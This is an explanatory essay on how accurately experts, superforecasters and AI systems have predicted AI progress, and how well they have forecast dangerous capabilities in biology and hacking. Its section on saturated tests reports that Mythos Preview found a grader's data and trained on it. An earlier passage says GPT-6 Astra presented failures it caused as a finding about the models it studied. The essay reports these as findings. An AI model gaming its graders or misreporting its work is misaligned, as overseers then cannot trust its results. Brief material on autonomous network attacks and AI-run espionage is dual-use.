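The best public models succeed about half the time on METR's tasks at a task length of 27 hours, while agents succeeded slightly less often on OpenAI's own work at two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation. Still, a clearly written task with an automatic check is easier than ordinary work, where the instructions may be vague and the right answer unknown.

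OpenAI's figures also have a weakness, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. As researchers come to trust the agents, they may assign harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also hold back tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make the agents look better than they are.

Epoch AI avoided this by fixing the tasks in advance. *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), by Hong, Burnham and Bye, describes giving models jobs that Epoch's employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They may have met the easier ones, though, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, so the score doesn't measure how close they are to replacing an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra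 set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index, so a safety team that knew only those scores would have thought them equally capable.

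Models also do worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. But in that case, and in Epoch's, people had to decide what counted as good work. Hand-graded tests are closer to the real question than benchmarks are, but they still rely on expert opinion for the grading.

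### AI systems as forecasters

Another way to depend less on human opinion is to have AI systems make the forecasts. They are now about as good as skilled people, at least on general questions about politics, economics and world events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a test called ForecastBench, announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that this means the two were statistically indistinguishable. In late August AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in a public tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. De Neufville likens such results to exhibition matches. Professionals still won the spring round of FutureEval, Metaculus's contest between AI systems and professional forecasters, according to BenWilson (2026) in *Pros Beat Bots,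 but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

This skill may not carry over to questions about AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. His example of a miss is from summer 2026, when they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. A single miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, although they may all come from one mistake about the pace of progress.

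De Neufville thinks the main advantage of AI forecasters is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on detailed research into how often similar things happened before. This helps with predicting elections, which have a long history, but much less with predicting whether a model will do something no model has done.

AI forecasters have also been weaker on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters. Many safety decisions depend on conditional questions, such as how many more cyberattacks there would be if a company released a model without safeguards.

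### When the tests run out

A test can only measure progress while some models still fail it. Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI's experts used to estimate the risk of cyberattacks, no longer measures progress among the strongest models. Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 puzzles Anthropic gave it in all ten attempts. METR added tasks to its own test suite in January 2026, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models pass almost everything in it.

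Saturation especially weakens the tests that developers use to rule out danger. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could automate its research. A model that could would pass a certain programming test 99% of the time, and one that couldn't would pass 20% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance drops to about 0.1%. A few generations later, models that can't automate research pass 95% of the time. If the developer again starts at 10%, its latest model will almost certainly pass, and the chance will still be about 10%.

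Researchers can write harder tests, as METR did for its November results, but this gets slower as models improve because somebody has to find out how long people take on the tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite, and used estimates for the rest. If horizons reach 270 hours, timing one person on one task of that length will take nearly seven working weeks, almost half the time the horizon takes to double. Strong models also find ways to cheat. During Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader would use to mark a forecasting task and trained its forecasting program on it. Anthropic excluded that result after checking the records.

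Even with a perfect test, somebody would have to decide what a score means for safety. Nobody knows whether a model could replace a research team once its time horizon reached 100 hours or 1,000 hours, or whether it never could. Simpler labels are also open to dispute. In September, in an earlier report also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave them. Both statements can be true, because the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, and many of the tasks may have been poorly defined.

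Anthropic faced all these difficulties with Mythos Preview. The model passed nearly every threshold in the company's set of automated research tasks, as its recent predecessors had, so Anthropic stopped counting those results as evidence that a model fell short. The slope test gave a ratio above or below 2, depending on the breakpoint. The company therefore went back to asking people, including 18 employees who answered a survey about the model. It concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, mainly because its Responsible Scaling Officer judged, from talking to employees and watching their work, that the model was not close to replacing them. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, and that it was less confident in the conclusion than for any earlier model.

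## Who has come closest in forecasting AI progress?

Anthropic relied on its employees' judgement of Mythos Preview because its tests were no longer conclusive. How much weight such judgements deserve depends partly on how well people close to AI have predicted its progress, and there are now about ten years of forecasts to check.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies had come closest, overestimating it slightly. If he is right, people more familiar with AI made better forecasts, and those with the most inside access made the best ones. But he looked at a short period in which AI progressed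 quickly, so it helps to start with earlier forecasts.

### AI researchers in 2016 and 2022

In 2016, Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. For each milestone, the researchers estimated how many years it would take until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading laboratory could achieve it.

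The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 got the overall pace of progress about right. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) graded their median answers six and a half years later. Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, while the researchers' answers implied about nine, and he calculated a Brier score of 0.19. If they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or to arrive 1.5 times as fast, they would have scored worse, at about 0.26 or 0.27.

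A score of 0.19 is only slightly better than the uncertainty term of 0.21, which is what someone would have scored by giving every milestone a 31% chance. That figure comes from the 10 milestones out of 32 that were reached, which nobody could have known in 2016. The researchers did have some idea of which milestones would come first, because their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones.

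The researchers' calibration is harder to judge because Levermore's calibration curve rests on only seven milestones at the 50% mark and one at 90%. He also rounded probabilities down. If the researchers gave a milestone a 10% chance by year three and a 50% chance by year ten, he counted it as 10% between those years, which makes them look more cautious than they were.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same panel for the magazine Asterisk and called its view of progress "just right". By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later or were overdue. Only one, beating the best human players at Angry Birds, fell outside the panel's 90% range, because AI still couldn't do it.

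Both verdicts depend on what counts as reaching a milestone. Levermore thought anywhere from 7 to 15 milestones could count as reached, partly because the survey asked what a top laboratory could do if it tried, and laboratories don't publish everything they can do. If the number were 15, the panel's forecasts would look clearly too slow. Alexander's list of dated achievements also varies, from 11 when he grades the 2016 panel to nine when he grades a later one, because the second list leaves out transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video.

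That later panel did much worse. In summer 2022, Grace put the same questions to 740 researchers. By the time Alexander wrote in 2023, all nine milestones on his second list had come earlier than the panel's median forecast, and eight had come before the date by which the panel gave them a 10% chance of happening. One was playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The panel expected this in 2027, but an AI system had already beaten champions at poker in 2019.

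Some researchers may have been confused by a question about something that had already happened. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided it met five milestones the panel had put four to ten years away. The count of nine early and none late is a little unfair, since the panel's earliest median date was 2024 and nothing could have been late yet. The eight milestones that arrived before their 10% dates are stronger evidence of poor calibration, because if the panel had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 would ever have come that early.

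Alexander suspects that whenever anyone asks, researchers say that problems that sound moderately hard are five to ten years away, and that they did so in 2022 as in 2016. If so, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because progress over the next six years happened to match the usual answer. The panel was also lucky to be graded before one of its forecasts proved far too late. Its median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, but AI was doing this by 2026.

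Other forecasters of the time also underestimated progress. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Contestants expected the best model in mid-2022 to score 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects, but it scored 68%. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, they expected about 13%, but the best model scored 50%. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the site Metaculus had also underestimated progress on benchmarks, even with prize money at stake.

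### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared domain experts with superforecasters on the same questions, which none of these contests did. Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group gave to four AI results that later occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages, and the last row is about winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

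| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results were independent, the domain experts would have given the combined outcome about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the pace of progress determined all four, the ratio is closer to 2.5. The truth is somewhere in between, so this is fairly good evidence that the experts had a more accurate view of how fast AI would progress that year, but weak evidence that they were better forecasters in general.

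Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. This gives some support to extending trends rather than asking for opinions, although the questions were somewhat favorable to the simple rules because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

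The institute had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose fears about the long term to trust. But people's accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk of AI causing a catastrophe this century.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best forecasts of benchmark scores came from a less selectively recruited group. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, about what would happen by the end of 2025. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but mostly five years or less, so there were few senior researchers among them. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

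Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes. People could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The last column shows the share of ranges that did.

| Question | Known value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
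| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Over the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 ranges contained the outcome, or 81%, almost exactly what good calibration would produce. Including the last two questions brings the figure down to 77%, which is still far better than the professionals who gave ranges for embankments and exchange rates. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing, so the share for that test may refer to the lower score.)

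Hundreds of people gave ranges, but they all predicted the same seven outcomes, so one more surprise could have changed the result a lot. Fewer than half of those who answered a question gave a range for it, and those who did were probably more careful, so the result may overstate how well calibrated the whole group was. Readers of the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini did much worse in a similar exercise. When he asked them for 90% ranges on questions about AI, their ranges were far too narrow on every question (Carlini, 2025).

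The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck too. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top score from 2% to about 24%. According to AI Digest (2025), people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was lower than o3's score at the end of 2024. People who answered afterwards overshot. The overall median of 40% was almost right because it combined forecasts that were much too low with forecasts that were somewhat too high.

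On Cybench, the forecasters were 20 points too low, but this wasn't entirely their fault. AI Digest had told them the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% with a newer model. Some forecasters also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because this would attract scrutiny, so their forecasts were partly about what companies would disclose.

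This problem was even worse for the questions about danger. At the time, OpenAI rated its models' risks in four areas from low to critical, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise. The median forecast for the chance of a rise was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both ratings rose. It was 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 40% for persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the rating system with one that left out persuasion.

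AI Digest decided that the new system made the weapons question impossible to resolve. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition of high risk. Without this question, the median forecasts on dangerous capabilities have a good Brier score of 0.14. Including it raises the score to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

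Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has put new questions about AI to a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. AI progress has already overtaken several of the panel's forecasts for 2026 and later.

| Question | Asked | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | Nov–Dec 2025 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
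| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, experts 3.4, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Early 2026 | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2033 | About level by July 2026 |

The large miss on the programming test probably wasn't due to luck, although the test is small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the 33% score, which a reader commented meant five of 15 problems. A model that could solve only 20% of such problems would get five or more right about 16% of the time. But later scores were higher, and Todd gives 53% as the best by the end of 2025.

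The time-horizon question used the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is shorter than METR's usual 50% horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview three days before the survey closed. Panel members had expected it to take about eight months to reach that length. Todd, a panel member, had forecast six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought this was on track.

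Superforecasters came closest to predicting when AI would match them at forecasting, a subject they knew better than the other groups did, and the public was furthest off. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for the middle group and 2033 for the public. AI systems drew roughly level in July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

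However, AI systems have only drawn level with superforecasters, not clearly beaten them. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared today's AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, working largely alone. A separate contest with current human forecasts gave a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals finished ahead of the best ten AI systems, but by a small margin that could easily have been chance. AI could still take until 2028 to pull clearly ahead, in which case the superforecasters would have been right.

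These results don't fit Todd's ranking very well. He ranks superforecasters below AI experts, and they did do worse on AI questions in the 2022 tournament. But in 2026 the two groups gave almost the same forecast for time horizons, and the superforecasters did better on ForecastBench. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was also earlier, 2028 compared with the experts' 2030. Superforecasters may have learned from their earlier misses.

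### Mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in a 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Problems. Todd reports that when AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median answer was later, about 2054, even though AI had improved in between.

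In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems. The researchers, surveyed less than two years earlier, had expected a wait of about 29 years. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The standing panel came closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040. Success in 2026 is consistent with that forecast. But the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Even people who expected fast progress in general could be badly wrong on this question. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, partly because he thought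 solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier than having new ideas.

A few people with better access to the laboratories did expect it. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or 18 months. OpenAI solved it first, about 20 months after his forecast. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a similar forecast in July 2025, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

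Hassabis's statement shows what inside access can add. He knew about a project that few outsiders had heard of, and he could judge how it was going. Outsiders could still use his statement, and some members of the standing panel gave high probabilities because of it. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate publicity. They had some reason to, since company leaders have also made many confident predictions that failed.

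### Company leaders and AI 2027

The website AI Forecast Ledger collects and grades prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled predictions. Only one had come true, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Three of the failed predictions came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of it. The fourth was AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

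Five predictions are too few to judge anyone by, and the website deliberately picks the loudest. Todd is kinder to the leaders, suggesting that anyone who assumed their six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. But if something predicted in six months takes 18, progress has run at a third of the stated pace. That error is much smaller than expecting 29 years for something that takes less than two, but it is still large for a safety team that has to decide whether to finish its safeguards by spring.

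Leaders also rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, so we can't tell whether they are well calibrated. An executive who says that something will happen by 2025 might mean that it is nearly certain or that it is slightly more likely than not. If she makes five predictions and two fail, that would be normal if she was 60% sure of each, but a bad sign if she was 95% sure. Nobody can calculate her Brier score without knowing what probabilities she had in mind.

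*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a more detailed forecast, written as a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The authors first estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and later at about 75%. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90% and considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. At 75% of the pace, a development that the story places a year after publication would take 16 months.

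*AI 2027* described what its authors saw as the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later, so slower progress than in the scenario doesn't necessarily mean they were too confident. Parts of the scenario were also too slow. For example, it had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

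### What AI can do and how people use it

The AI Digest forecasters did well on most benchmarks but badly on revenue, which came out at nearly twice their median forecast. Unlike benchmark scores, revenue depends on how many people buy the models and at what price, as well as on what the models can do.

Epoch AI checked whether the survey's design had contributed to the miss. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' annualized revenue was actually about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, so with the correct figure they would have predicted at most about $19 billion. Revenue instead grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the miss.

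Forecasters kept underestimating AI revenue in 2026. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two passed $100 billion in July. Todd expected the leading companies to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, and he thinks he may have overcorrected. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

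The cautious forecasters were right about AI's wider effects. Most expected little change in economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been little. The AI Digest forecasters expected public concern about technology to rise to about three times its actual level. Some of them predicted that job losses would cause a surge of worry, which didn't come.

This may explain some of the company leaders' misses. Amodei's and Altman's failed predictions were about people using AI at work, which takes longer than building a model that can do the work. An engineer who correctly predicts that a model will be able to write a program may still be wrong about how soon other companies will let it write theirs. The same distinction applies to misuse. Someone can predict that a model will be able to help with a cyberattack without knowing anything about criminals, but they need that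 knowledge to predict how many more attacks there will be.

### Better calibrated, or only more optimistic?

Todd's ranking of groups by accuracy nearly matches a ranking by how much progress they expected, so the top groups may have ranked high only because progress was fast in that period. Distinguishing accuracy from optimism requires looking at cases where optimism would not have helped.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in climate technology. On these questions, the domain experts were further off than the superforecasters because they again expected more progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes, and domain experts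 had expected 600,000.

AI and climate experts are mostly different people, so this doesn't prove that AI experts would do badly in a slow period. But it suggests that specialists tend to expect more of a technology than superforecasters do, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the technology moves quickly but less accurate otherwise. The near-tie across all 38 questions fits this explanation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also gives a reason to expect optimism from the researchers who answer surveys, which is that people who believe in the field's potential may be more likely to work in it.

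Optimism alone can't explain the results within the AI Digest survey. People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected this later, but they were no more accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin well within what chance could produce. The two groups may have been similarly accurate because the 2025 scores happened to fall between their forecasts.

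Forecasters can also be tested on whether they predict which AI abilities will come first. Expecting fast progress doesn't help them do this, because it makes every predicted date earlier. Levermore's shuffling showed that the 2016 panel could predict the order. The 2022 panel could barely do it, since the correlation between its predicted order and the order in which AI reached the milestones was only 0.1 to 0.2. It expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first. Both panels consisted of published AI researchers, so subject knowledge didn't reliably enable them to predict the order well.

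The 2022 tournament has other questions that resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts, who gave it nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters only slightly, because they gave that outcome about 1.1 times the probability that the experts did.

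## How well are dangerous capabilities forecast?

Safety teams need to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and how much harm would follow, as well as how fast AI is progressing in general. Few people have written down forecasts about these dangers, and even fewer of those forecasts have resolved. So far, models have tended to score high on tests of dangerous knowledge sooner than people expected, but they have helped beginners in a laboratory less than people expected.

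### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions written by expert virologists about laboratory methods and why experiments fail. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI developer's account of its own model, therefore treats the VCT as a measure of risky knowledge, not of a model's ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

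*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The participants then considered 13 possible AI capabilities. If AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the median expert thought the risk would be 1.5%.

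Most participants didn't expect AI to match that team until after 2030. But the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Most of the forecasts were at least five years too late. AI had probably also reached a second of the 13 capabilities, which involved long written answers about biological threats. The two forecasting errors may really be a single mistake, since both depended on how fast models were improving at biology.

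The experts gave both the 0.3% and 1.5% figures in the same survey, before o3's result was known, so the rise does not show that they changed their minds after hearing about it. The 1.5% figure was their estimate of the risk under conditions they thought were years away, but those conditions were met within months. After that, 0.3% was five times too low by the experts' own reasoning and should no longer have been quoted as their view.

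The experts might not have accepted the higher figure, though. Later that year the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the same kind of outbreak. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median estimate was still 0.3%, even though AI had by then matched the virologists on the VCT. The two surveys aren't fully comparable because they had different mixes of people. The second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, but that should have raised the estimate.

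Some people in the second survey may not have heard about o3's score. Others may have known about it but thought it less important than it would have seemed as a hypothetical. If so, asking experts how worried they would be if a model passed some test is a poor guide to how worried they will be when one does.

Epoch AI looked at why the AI Digest forecasters had underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for weapons risk. Many had argued that models would struggle to come up with truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to someone with basic training, which the forecasters didn't expect.

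Epoch AI considers this miss consistent with the 2025 study, which showed that experts had underestimated a test score. Epoch AI describes the study as showing that they had drastically underestimated uplift, but a test score is not the same as uplift. Epoch AI's verdict on the rating was a judgement about how much help GPT-5.2 could give, and nobody had counted how many people the model had actually enabled to do anything.

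### A trial with 153 beginners

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and see what they can do with it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for parts of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

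Only five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed all three core tasks. Before the results came out, the people in the institute's second survey had predicted both success rates:

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
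| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's forecast fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Chance doesn't explain the forecasting error for the model group. Even if the true success rate had been the superforecasters' 16%, there would have been only about a 0.4% chance that four or fewer of the 77 people would succeed. The difference between the superforecasters' 8% forecast for the internet group and the actual result could easily be due to chance.

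The virologists did worst, although they knew most about the work. The gaps between the groups' forecasts in the table weren't statistically significant. But Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of having no virologists in the top 15 would be only about 1.5%.

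Virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for beginners, or they may be used to beginners who have a teacher. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, had consulted experts and run a pilot, but they also greatly underestimated how hard the tasks would be for beginners. The exception was keeping human cells alive, which was easier than they had expected.

The virologists' forecasts look better when judged by how much the AI models helped. Their median forecasts imply that the models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that the models would double it. (These ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what individuals thought.) Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues later used a statistical model that pooled results from all the tasks. It estimated that access to AI made people 1.3 times as likely to complete the core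 tasks, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists' forecast is closest to this estimate, though the range also includes the superforecasters'. The virologists may therefore have misjudged mainly how well beginners would do, and only slightly how much AI would help them.

The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so it doesn't prove that the models were useless. People with models did somewhat better at keeping cells alive (69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without), and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. This suggests that the models helped somewhat, but much less than the VCT scores might lead one to expect.

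Hong and colleagues give two possible reasons for the gap. Experts write the questions in tests like the VCT in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have; 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive, so more use alone might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

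Using the models also seems to have made people less impressed by them. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and its results may not apply to later ones such as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic thinks could meaningfully help someone make a known weapon. After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with access to models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These new forecasts may be too low, even though the forecasters had previously overestimated the models.

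The result changed their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second time, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable, because the estimate included laboratory accidents and attacks by trained biologists, and a trial with beginners provides little evidence about either.

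### Forecasts of hacking ability

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which draws on classified intelligence, judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that the more advanced uses of AI in hacking were unlikely before 2025. This seems to have been about right. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025.

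In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a roughly 25% to 35% chance. The NCSC expected that skilled hackers would still need to be involved, but also warned that technical surprise was likely.

In 2026, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network from start to finish in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. A later version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete.

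These tests don't show that the NCSC was wrong, because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. The closest real case from before these tests fits the forecast fairly well. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out about 80% to 90% of a spying campaign, with people doing the rest.

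The NCSC's forecast will also be hard to score, because the NCSC didn't define "advanced" or say how little human involvement would count as "fully automated". Reasonable people could disagree about whether a given attack proved the forecast wrong.

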